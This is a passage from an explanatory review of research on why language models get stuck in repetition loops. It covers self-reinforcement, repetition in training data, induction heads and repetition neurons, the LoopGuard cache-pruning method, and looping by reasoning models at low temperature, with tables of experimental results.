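Here pₙ is the probability of a token in copy n, and pₙ₋₁ is its probability in the previous copy. The loss is smallest when pₙ equals λ times pₙ₋₁. With λ at 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. The researchers alternated training on this loss with an equal amount of ordinary training, so that the model would keep its ability to repeat names and set phrases.

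They then had the model continue Wikipedia passages for 100 words by greedy decoding. The table compares DITTO with ordinary training and with a version of unlikelihood training, an older method that lowers the probability of words already in the text.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 |
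| Unlikelihood | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | n/a |

Training with DITTO cut repeated sentences by four-fifths and made the model slightly better at predicting human text. Human judges preferred its output to that of a model trained the ordinary way 84% of the time. When the researchers fed the DITTO model repeated sentences, the probability it assigned to them fell with each copy.

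This fits the account but doesn't isolate self-reinforcement. With λ at 0.5, the loss also discourages the first repetition, so the model may have looped less because it started fewer loops. The unlikelihood results suggest that starting fewer loops matters a good deal. Unlikelihood training left fewer repeated sentences than DITTO did, even though Xu and colleagues report that self-reinforcement persisted under it. This is possible because self-reinforcement has little effect when a model rarely repeats a sentence even once.

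DITTO's effect also depended on the length of the artificial texts. After training on texts of only 150 tokens, the probabilities dropped at first but gradually rose again as the repetition continued. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, where DITTO reduced repeated four-token sequences only from 32.6% to 28.3%.

A more direct test changes the text where a loop begins rather than the model. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) replaces only the first two tokens of a loop, choosing from the model's top two candidates at each step, and then lets the model continue. Under greedy decoding, the share of outputs dominated by a short repeating pattern fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Under sampling, it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but a fresh draw might have avoided some of those loops anyway. Greedy decoding always gives the same continuation for the same text, so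 the whole improvement there comes from the two changed tokens. Most of those loops depended on how they started, and the remaining 10.8% suggests that some prompts lead to a loop through more than one continuation.

### Repetition in the training text

Models readily copy repeated sentences even though they have seen almost none. One explanation is that human text often repeats words, and models learn to make use of this. Yan and colleagues found that in English Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a stretch of 1,024 tokens, the more likely it was to occur again. For example, an article that has mentioned a crater five times will probably mention it a sixth time. A model that learned this pattern and applied it to longer and longer phrases would end up repeating sentences.

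Li and colleagues tested the link with training data in two ways. They first sorted five collections of text by how repetitive each passage was, cut each collection into six parts of equal size, and trained a GPT-2 model on every part. The measure was the share of two-token sequences that are not new:

repetition = 1 − (number of different two-token sequences) / (number of all two-token sequences)

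Models that learned from more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they magnified the repetition more than tenfold.

Passages that differ in repetition probably differ in subject and style too, so the second test kept the training text the same. During training, the researchers randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention, so it had to predict the next word without them. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens. On Wikitext-103, hiding repeated phrases cut the share of repeated two-token sequences in the output from 47% to 10%. The share was 38% with the control and 3.6% in human text. Learning from repeated words therefore accounts for most of the repetition in this model.

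Li and colleagues conclude that self-reinforcement is a by-product of repetition in the training data. This is compatible with feedback, because the training text explains how the weights came to favour copying, and feedback happens when a model with those weights reads its own output. The method also raised the model's perplexity on human text from 22 to 28, so a model that can't learn from repeated words predicts ordinary writing less well.

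Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, produced the starkest contrast. They trained the base version of GPT-2 from scratch on three sets of 20,000 examples and counted how many of its greedy continuations fell into loops:

| Training examples | Continuations that looped |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Wikipedia passages | 60.4% |
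| 30 unrelated sentences | 96.0% |
| 30 unrelated sentences with almost no words in common nearby | 1.7% |

In the last set, any five neighbouring sentences shared at most one token, usually the full stop. In both the second and third sets, the sentences don't follow from one another, so incoherence can't explain the gap between 96% and 1.7%. The shared words probably explain it, though sentences that don't share even "the" must be rather odd English and may differ in other ways.

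The same study found that models learn to repeat before they learn much else. Early in training on a small sample of text, GPT-2 predicted a word that had already appeared in the context at about 90% of positions. It gradually learned to predict new words, but it still repeated far too much when its error on unseen text was lowest, which is when developers would normally stop training. Guan and Huang's remedy, self-contrastive training, uses an early copy of the model as an example of what to avoid. It reduced repetition but did not eliminate loops.

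Training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* compares models trained on the same text, feeding each one only its last two tokens and always picking the most likely next token. From 96 random starts, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model ended up repeating a single token forever 43% of the time, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size did so 5% of the time. The difference between the two families held across a wide range of sizes. It is unclear how far this applies to real text, since models normally read far more than two tokens, and in four of six models the behaviour disappeared once the window reached 16 tokens.

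### Newer models

Most of these experiments used GPT-2 or models of about its size, trained only to continue text. Larger models repeat less, up to a point. Li and colleagues found that greedy output from the OPT family became much less repetitive as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but improved little after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a lot.

Training on instructions can reduce repetition, depending on the text. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 48% of the two-token sequences in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's output were repeats. This fell to 15% after further training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. It rose to 54% after training on instructions they had built from Wikipedia passages, which contain more repetition, and a mixture of the two sets gave 42%. Training a model to follow instructions is evidently not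 enough by itself to stop it repeating. Alpaca's low repetition may explain why it worked better, although the two sets differ in many other ways.

Chen and Wang tested eleven more recent models, all trained to follow instructions. The models have between 1.5 and 9 billion weights and come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, plus one reasoning model. All of them showed the self-reinforcement effect. The probability of a typical token climbed steeply over the first few copies, and in most models it kept rising slowly after that. After 200 copies, the odds in favour of continuing the loop were about 400 to 1 in the weakest case and 66 million to 1 in the strongest. These odds are medians, and a loop breaks at its least certain token, so a whole sentence is less likely to repeat than the figures suggest.

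Post-training had therefore not removed the effect, at least for bare repeated text with no user request before it. Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads, parts of the network that match the current text to an earlier passage and continue it the same way. How often these models loop depends on what they are writing. At recommended settings, one model that Chen and Wang tested looped in 0% of its prose outputs and 21% of its structured-text outputs, and another looped in 7% and 16%. Three others ranged from 1% to 34% on structured text. Tables and lists repeat the same labels in every row, which may be enough to start a loop.

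*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds little looping in several instruction-tuned models but reports that severe loops have returned with reasoning models. None of these studies measured how strong self-reinforcement is in the largest commercial assistants.

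## What happens inside the network when text repeats

The experiments on repeated sentences changed a model's input and measured its output. With open models, researchers can also record the model's internal calculations and switch off parts of the network. A part that becomes more active during a loop may be causing the loop or only responding to it. If switching it off stops more loops than switching off random parts does, the part probably helps cause them.

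### Attention and induction heads

Most language models are stacks of layers, and each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network. A head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query, q, with the key kᵢ of each token i so far, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

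weightᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

The product q · kᵢ is large when the query and key match well, and d is the length of each list. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, so a token with a weight of 0.9 supplies nearly all of it.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first found induction heads in tiny two-layer models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by how they behave on a repeated string of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises the probability of that token coming next.

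Take the six tokens "The library is closed. The". A head in a lower layer first attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward:

| Position | Token | Copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | nothing |
| 2 | library | The |
| 3 | is | library |
| 4 | closed | is |
| 5 | . | closed |
| 6 | The | . |

The induction head, in a higher layer, then processes position 6. Its query for "The" matches only position 2, where the right-hand column contains "The". The head gives position 2 most of its attention weight, reads "library" there and raises the probability of "library" as the seventh token. If the model writes "library", the match moves to position 3 and "is" becomes more likely. The whole sentence can repeat this way, one token at a time. The circuit needs two layers because the second head uses the first one's result, and the researchers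 found no induction heads in one-layer models.

This rule works for any tokens, which would explain why models copied the nonsense sentences that Xu and colleagues gave them. It could also link "Here is the new version" to "Unfortunately" in the librarian's notices. The rest of the network also affects the probabilities, so an induction head can make a word more likely without determining which word the model produces.

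### What it costs to remove them

Suppose a prompt shows a model how to sort letters: "invoice: finance, complaint: support, invoice:". The circuit that repeats a sentence also produces "finance" here. Learning from examples in the prompt, known as in-context learning, usually needs looser matching, because the new case is rarely identical to an old one. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads can match similar tokens as well as identical ones, and that these heads may account for most in-context learning.

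"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, as induction heads formed. When a change to the network's design made the heads form at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted to match. Switching off the heads in small models greatly reduced the ability. The paper describes its evidence as causal for small models and correlational for large ones.

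Later work extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports switching off all the induction heads in models that had learned to predict artificial token sequences from the context. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then predicted no better than chance, while a 3-billion-weight model did much worse than before but still better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads did little harm.

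Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured the harm and the benefit of switching off induction heads in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. To measure the harm, they gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to classify another item. In one task, strings like "XHXH" had the label "Foo" and patternless strings like "ZEWF" had the label "Bar". Across five such tasks, switching off the 3% of heads that scored highest as induction heads lowered accuracy on patterned items by 53 to 77 percentage points. Accuracy on patternless items rose, which suggests that the model had partly shifted towards answering "Bar". Overall accuracy across the two equal-sized classes still fell by 19 to 31 points, a large drop on a task where guessing gets half the answers right.

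To measure the benefit, the researchers took 100 texts in which greedy decoding had produced a loop and switched off the same heads where the loop began. Repetition fell sharply, and it fell somewhat when they switched off random heads instead, so induction heads do contribute to verbatim loops in this model. However, repetition rose again when they removed more than the top 3% of induction heads.

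### Repetition neurons

The feed-forward part of each layer contains many thousands of neurons, each of which produces one number for every token. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a loop starts. They used three English models (Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B) and a Japanese model with 1.8 billion weights. From each one they collected 1,000 texts in which the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals. They then scored every neuron:

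Δ = average activity in the first 30 tokens of the loop − average activity in the 30 tokens before it

The loop here begins with the second appearance of the repeated text. Only a few neurons had very high scores. The last layer held more of these repetition neurons than any other, with a second, smaller peak in the middle of the network. In Gemma-2B, the four highest-scoring neurons became more active as the repetition went on, much as the probabilities rise in the self-reinforcement effect.

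That finding is only a correlation, so Hiraoka and Inui also took 100 new looping texts per model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where each loop began. The number of looping texts fell by up to 25%, or up to 35% with the best settings, and switching off random neurons had less effect. One text had listed things to love about a home and become stuck on "The driveway?". It continued in ordinary prose when 600 of Gemma-2B's 294,912 neurons were switched off. The researchers conclude that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. This is a loose estimate, since other parts of the network may compensate when these neurons are off.

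They also did the reverse, adding 1.0 to the repetition neurons' activity in texts that had not looped. This caused more loops than doing the same to random neurons. In one case, the model finished its sentence and then copied text from before the intervention, so the change seems to have triggered copying rather than simply damaged the model. But boosting random neurons also caused many loops, and boosting 500 repetition neurons made Gemma-2B much worse at predicting ordinary text. Some of the added loops therefore probably came from damage to the model.

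The effect of switching off these neurons depends on which layers they are in. Doan and colleagues switched off 250 at a time in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off neurons in the last fifth of the layers cut repetition by up to 40%, but it also lowered accuracy on patterned items by 38 to 68 points. Switching off neurons in the middle fifth also reduced repetition, and accuracy fell by at most 7 points. In Czech-to-English translation without examples, switching off the middle neurons lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, by 0.8 points, while switching off the late ones lowered it by 12. This suggests that at least some of the mechanism behind loops is separate from the mechanism for learning from examples.

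Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. Their evidence is that switching off both did more damage than switching off either one. The same result could occur if the heads and neurons worked independently, so it is uncertain whether the heads act first. Hiraoka and Inui had earlier compared the locations of the heads and neurons, and found shared peaks in Gemma-2B but no strong alignment in Pythia or LLaMA.

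Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, intervened on features instead of neurons. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks a layer's activity into patterns called features, only a few of which are active at once. In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers raised features to between 1.5 and 2 times their normal level and labelled those that made the output repetitive "repetition features". Boosting these features causes repetition almost by definition, since the researchers chose them for that effect. Turning them off reduced repetition, which is better evidence of their role.

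### Two ways into the same loop

The same loop may have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested this by getting Pythia models to produce the same repeated words in two ways. They gave the 1.4-billion-weight model the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue by greedy decoding. About 82% of the openings led to repetition, and these became the "natural" prompts. For the second set, they removed the original opening and showed the model the repeated text twice, so that it had a pattern to copy.

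The model gave the repeated words a high probability from the start with the natural prompts, but with the copying prompts the probability started low and rose steeply once the text had repeated. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the prompts. They kept only natural openings that led to a loop, then removed those openings from the copying set.

Researchers estimated how much each attention head favoured the next word of the loop over the most likely word outside it. Nearly all heads favoured the loop at least slightly with natural prompts, but with copying prompts most had little effect and a few opposed it. Two heads favoured the loop with both kinds of prompt, though with natural prompts they became strongly active only at the second repetition. Another head favoured the loop with natural prompts and opposed it with copying prompts, and a fourth was strongly active only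 with copying prompts.

Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop may start through one mechanism and then trigger copying once the context contains two identical passages. If so, feedback could sustain a loop that another mechanism started.

The two kinds of loop also responded differently to nucleus sampling. A copying prompt about a pirated *Mortal Kombat* film produced the same loop at p = 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The matching natural prompt looped about a different film at 0.2 and produced unrelated text at the higher settings. The copying loops also kept their wording better across the whole set when the prompt already contained several repetitions.

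The researchers didn't switch off any heads, so their findings about them are correlational. The differences were smaller in the 70-million-weight model, which relied on the same two heads in both conditions. A 6.9-billion-weight model showed a broadly similar pattern to the 1.4-billion-weight model, but the researchers treat those results with more caution because they ran it at reduced numerical precision.

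### LoopGuard

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changed which earlier tokens the heads could attend to, without changing the heads or neurons themselves. A model normally stores the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Deleting a token's entry from the cache stops the heads from attending to that token but leaves it in the visible text.

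The researchers associate loops with attention stuck on a short stretch near the end of the text. Their attention maps, which come from selected heads in four layers, show narrow vertical stripes because the heads keep attending to the same few tokens. This evidence is correlational and doesn't measure how common such heads are.

They also explain mathematically why the pattern could persist. In these models, the match score s between positions t and i depends on the contents of the two positions and the distance between them. If the text repeats every P tokens and the queries and keys nearly repeat too, then

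s(t, i) ≈ s(t − P, i − P)

The head therefore attends in nearly the same way as it did one round earlier and produces nearly the same output. This explains how a loop could continue once the text is already repeating, but not how the loop starts.

Memory limits can make the problem worse, because some systems respond to them by keeping only part of the cache. One method, H2O, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, which during a loop are likely to be the repeated ones. Another, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

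LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three warning signs: fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct, the text compresses to less than 12% of its size, or the model's top choice has had a probability above 90% for six steps in a row. It intervenes when at least two of these signs are present and a further check finds that the repetition persists. It then cuts the cache to a fixed size, which was 1,024 tokens in the tests, keeping the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of older text, and some of the recent text without the repeated blocks. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps less of the recent text.

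The researchers tested it on LoopBench, a set of 500 prompts they designed to cause loops. In 300 of them, the model must extract names from long, messy news transcripts and list them in a strict format. One model ended up listing the U.S. Air Force Academy over and over. The other 200 supply a story and tell the model to draft an interpretation, correct itself, expand on it and repeat. All outputs used greedy decoding with a limit of 2,500 tokens. The table shows the share that looped until they reached or nearly reached the limit:

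| Prompts | Model | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lists | Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Name lists | Llama3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Self-correction | Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Self-correction | Llama3.2-1B | 94.7% | 98.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

These reductions are very large. The small differences matter less, partly because some of the self-correction percentages don't fit the test as described. With 200 prompts and identical results each time a prompt is run, every rate should be a multiple of 0.5%.

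LoopBench also favours LoopGuard because it counts an output as a loop only if it has few distinct tokens and compresses well, and LoopGuard uses the same two criteria, with the same thresholds, to detect loops. LoopBench doesn't measure whether the extracted names are right. Still, outputs averaged about 1,300 to 1,500 tokens with LoopGuard, compared with about 2,400 to 2,500 with the full cache, so many must have ended well before the limit. On a separate test of question answering over long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6, against 50.5 with the full cache.

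Discarding text was not enough by itself. Continually pruning the cache, without waiting for a loop, still left 79.8% of outputs looping. Acting only on the model's confidence left 35.4% looping, and the full method left 1.3%.

Because the researchers changed the cache during generation, the experiment shows a causal effect in these two small models. It suggests that stored copies of the repeated text feed back into generation and help keep a loop going. However, LoopGuard also removes much of the original prompt, and the researchers didn't test deleting the same number of ordinary recent tokens at the same moment. The results therefore can't show that the stuck attention heads are the cause.

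### Mistakes that return in new wording

These studies explain how models copy words. Hiraoka and Inui looked for ten identical tokens in a row, Mahaut and Franzon looked for exact cycles, and LoopGuard checks for too few distinct tokens. An assistant that wrongly dates a treaty to 1848 and later says it was signed "two years before 1850" repeats its mistake without triggering any of these tests. Xu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that LoopGuard may miss output that repeats the same meaning in different words.

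Looser matching might extend the explanation to some of these cases. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads contribute to more abstract pattern completion as well as literal copying. *Induction Meets Biology* reports that models trained on protein sequences use a mechanism for approximate repeats that also handles exact ones. But a reworded mistake may not resemble the original position by position the way a mutated protein segment does.

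The librarian's case is in between, since the apologies vary but "Unfortunately" returns unchanged. A researcher could switch off a model's induction heads and see whether the word appears less often. The result would be hard to interpret, because the same heads may also help the model follow the instruction not to write it.

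## Why reasoning models get stuck at low temperature

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, often restating facts, checking earlier steps or starting again. Loops in this text often form around a step that the model can't get past. They resemble the librarian's case more than GPT-2's loops about craters and universities, because the model is attempting something and failing. Lower temperatures make these loops more common, and the reasons help to distinguish the effect of feedback from that of a standing cause.

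### Loops on competition problems

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1, in steps of 0.2. Each response could run to about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

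This definition is strict so that it excludes harmless repetition, such as repeated use of the same algebraic expression. Counting any ten tokens that appeared ten times raised the rate for QwQ-32B from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases inspected were harmless.

All nine models looped under greedy decoding, and they looped less as the temperature rose. The table shows the greedy results:

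| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Distillation trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. QwQ-32B is the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models, yet the smaller student loops in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. A student that perfectly learned its teacher's probabilities would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues point to errors in learning as a key cause. Larger models in the same family loop less, which is consistent with this explanation because they should learn more accurately. But size can't be the only factor, because the distilled Qwen model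 with 32 billion weights loops about nine times as often as QwQ-32B, which is the same size.

Models also generally loop more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the 20 easiest with the 20 hardest under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones. Hard problems may also require longer responses, which give loops more opportunity to start. The Phi-4 models, however, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, with lines like "We'll produce answer in plain text."

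### Two loops from one small model

OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in a loop on a problem that randomly pairs the letters A to L into six two-letter words, puts the letters of each word in alphabetical order, and then lists the words alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, but then kept repeating that each word consists of its two letters in order. It never made the useful observation that if the last word contains G, no pair can have both letters from H to L.

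The other problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The model worked out that the digits in the odd positions and the digits in the even positions must each add up to 18. Then it set the last digit aside and required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. It called this a contradiction, went back to the divisibility rule, derived 18 again and made the same mistake. It did this about five more times. This fits the definition of an apology loop, although no user had complained and the model never apologized.

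The researchers cut off both responses where the model got stuck and had the student and the teacher each continue from the same text. They sampled 50 continuations per model at two temperatures and used GPT-5 to judge which made progress. For the second problem, they also tested a later point, where the student had begun listing the same sums over and over.

| Starting point | Student, 0.7 | Teacher, 0.7 | Student, 1.0 | Teacher, 1.0 |
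|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, final loop | 2% | 68% | 16% | 64% |
| Digits, first contradiction | 38% | 100% | 42% | 96% |
| Digits, final loop | 20% | 68% | 54% | 84% |

This test keeps the context fixed and changes the model, so the differences within each row must come from the weights. When continuing from the first contradiction in the student's text, the teacher repaired the mistake and reached the right answer in all five of its greedy continuations, so the text up to that point did not make a loop inevitable.

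However, the teacher also got stuck in all five greedy continuations from the later point in the digits problem. By then the context contained several rounds of the student's confusion, which Pipis and colleagues suggest may have drawn the teacher into the loop. That would be feedback, but the two points also require different next steps, which could account for the different results. A controlled test would give the teacher the later step after a version of the same work without the confusion.

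### When the right step is hard to recognize

Pipis and colleagues use the term "risk aversion" for the pattern in the letters problem. The model keeps taking an easy step that makes no progress, such as restating a fact, because it can't identify the harder step that would.

They show how ordinary training can produce this. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own right step. The training text takes the right step with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes an easy step that is the same in every situation. A learner that can't tell the situations apart has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. If it gives the easy step a probability of q₀ and the hard steps q₁ to qₙ, its average loss is

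loss = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

The learner minimizes its loss by matching how often each step occurs overall, which means q₀ = p and each hard step has a probability of (1 − p) / n.

If p is 0.3 and n is 5, the right step appears in the training text 70% of the time, so a perfect learner using greedy decoding would always take it. The confused learner can't tell the right step from four others, so it divides the 0.7 equally among the five, giving each 0.14. The easy step keeps its 0.3, so greedy decoding picks it. The same would happen if the 0.7 were divided among three steps, since each would get about 0.23.

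If the easy step leads back to the same decision, greedy decoding takes it forever. Sampling gets away, but a lower temperature makes this slower, because it exaggerates the easy step's lead:

| Temperature | Chance of the easy step | Average easy steps before another one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0 | 100% | no end |

The chance in each row is the same at every visit, no matter how many times the model has already gone back. Risk aversion can therefore produce an endless loop even when repeating a step doesn't make the model more likely to repeat it again.

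### The star-graph task

Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on a kind of maze to check whether real networks behave this way. The start leads to a junction with five separate branches, one of which leads to the goal. The network reads the connections in shuffled order, along with the start and the goal, and then writes a walk one point at a time. The training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

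Most steps are easy because every point beyond the junction has only one way forward. At the junction, the network has to work out which of the five branches leads to the goal. Earlier research found that networks trained to predict the next token fail at this choice and guess.

The main network had 85 million weights. Under greedy decoding, it often alternated between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, whereas guessing a branch would succeed in 20%. At a temperature of 0.2, it went back from the junction about six times per walk, somewhat fewer than the simple calculation predicts. With shorter branches, the same network learned to make the right choice almost every time and hardly ever looped.

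Smaller networks looped even in the mazes with short branches. Under greedy decoding, a network with two layers went back about 10 times per walk and one with a single layer about 53 times, while the full network with 12 layers never did. A lack of capacity can therefore have the same effect as a choice that training fails to teach, which might explain why small reasoning models loop more. (These figures are from a corrected version of the study. The researchers retrained the networks after learning that their training code had mishandled padding tokens.)

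### Returning to the same wrong branch

The repeated mistake in the digits problem looks different, because the model moved forward each time. To explain it, Pipis and colleagues propose that a network's errors persist over time. They changed the training walks so that each one chose a branch at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. With this change, the right probability for each branch is 0.2, and the junction is easy to learn.

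The trained network gave each of the five branches a probability close to 0.2, but it slightly favoured some and tended to favour the same ones on later visits. Under greedy decoding, it visited its most frequent branch about 12 times per walk and reached the goal in 44% of mazes. At all the higher temperatures tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time. Greedy decoding would suit this version of the task poorly even with a perfect learner, because five equal probabilities don't favour an untried branch.

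Self-conditioning could explain the persistence if each visit to a branch made another visit more likely. The researchers tested this by looking at the network's second choice, which greedy decoding doesn't take. The top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, and the second choice on 60%. Reinforcement of the branch just taken can't easily explain the second choice's persistence, though it may explain part of it, because the top choice sometimes changed and a second choice could have been the top one earlier.

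When the network was instead trained on walks that favoured unvisited branches, it never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and always found the goal.

Another version combines a hard choice with persistent errors, and this one does involve feedback. Out of ten branches, the training walks take the right one half the time and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. A network that can't tell the branches apart gives each a probability of 0.1. After it tries one of those four wrong branches and comes back, it can recognize only that branch. It should now give that branch 0.125 and split the remaining 0.875 evenly among the other nine, which get about 0.097 each, so the branch that just failed becomes the most likely choice.

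The trained network's behavior was consistent with this calculation. Under greedy decoding, it visited its most frequent branch about 17 times per walk and solved 15% of mazes, compared with 80% at a temperature of 1. Pipis and colleagues offer the calculation only as a possible explanation. An assistant that has given a wrong date might be in a similar position, because the wrong date is already in the context while the right one is among many dates it can't tell apart.

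### Growing confidence

Risk aversion and persistent errors can both cause loops without the probability of repeating rising, but in real responses it does rise. In both of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses, the probability of the top token climbed towards 1 once the final loop had started, as expected from the self-reinforcement effect. Pipis and colleagues call this effect a catalyst, meaning it strengthens a loop that something else has started.

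They reproduced it in the maze by making one training walk in a thousand go back and forth between the start and the junction. With these walks in the training data, the probability of going back rose towards 1 in most greedy walks as the loop continued, whereas without them it stayed near 0.3 or drifted down. At a temperature of 0.2, adding them raised the average number of returns from 6 to 34 and reduced the success rate from 20% to 10%.

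These two networks nearly separate the two causes. The hard choice at the junction accounts for about six returns, and feedback multiplies that number by more than five. The ratio depends heavily on the setting, though. In the version with random branches, looping walks made up 1% of the training data and caused the average probability of the favourite branch to rise from 0.21 to 0.80 over ten visits under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.2, the looping walks barely changed the results, because sampling usually broke the repetition before the probability could build up.

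### Why temperature is a stopgap

Raising the temperature makes a loop easier to leave, but it doesn't make the model better at identifying the right step. Pipis and colleagues therefore call it a stopgap, and their best evidence is the length of the responses. They trained a network on walks that sometimes explored a wrong branch. At a temperature of 1, the network's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Within the same length limit, the network reached the goal 72% of the time, while a perfect learner nearly always did.

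Temperature worked much better when the errors were small. In the version with random branches, the network's walks averaged 29.6 tokens at a temperature of 1, compared with 29.9 for a perfect learner.

The real models look more like the case with large errors. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 students rarely loop, but they still write substantially longer responses than their teacher. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that extra length is not a sign of deeper thought, since models with longer chains of thought also repeated more four-token sequences. Qwen3.5-4B's chains were especially repetitive on the benchmarks where it did worst. Longer text inevitably contains some repetition, but manual inspection confirmed that many of these chains were stuck in loops.

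A low temperature can also make nucleus sampling more likely to keep a model stuck in a loop. Chen and Wang point out that some software applies the temperature before it discards unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, a token's probability then rises from 0.83 to about 0.91, making that token the only candidate at p = 0.9. Lowering the temperature doesn't have this effect in software that discards tokens first.

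The maze is much simpler than real reasoning. It has a short list of possible moves, so the researchers can say exactly which ones make progress and how likely each is. In a real chain of thought, the same step can be worded in countless ways, and several causes may act together. The responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B are consistent with the proposed mechanisms, but they are two examples from one small model, judged by another model. The case for errors in learning is stronger than the case for either mechanism, because it rests on the gap between students and teachers, which also appeared on science questions.

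### Circular reasoning

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, tested a wider range of models on 700 problems chosen to cause loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. They named the set LoopBench, but it is not the one used to test LoopGuard. They distinguish statement loops, which repeat sentences, from numerical loops, which repeat digits. The table gives the share of responses with each kind, by temperature:

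| Model | Statement, 0.1 | Statement, 0.6 | Statement, 1.0 | Numerical, 0.1 | Numerical, 0.6 | Numerical, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61% | 45% | 4% | 31% | 17% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 36% | 2% | 21% | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8% | 4% | 1% | 33% | 26% | 18% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33% | 13% | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% |

Statement loops became much less common as the temperature rose. The higher-temperature settings also let the models choose from more candidate tokens, which may explain part of the drop. Numerical loops persisted more, and for Phi-4-reasoning they became more common. But some of them may not be failures. One sample problem is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point, and the test counts more than 500 tokens of repeating digits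 as a loop.

At a temperature of 0.6, the open reasoning models produced statement loops in 4% to 45% of responses, compared with at most 3% for base and instruction-tuned models. The commercial models, which ran at their default settings, looped less often. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, produced statement loops in about 0.3% of responses in their reasoning modes.

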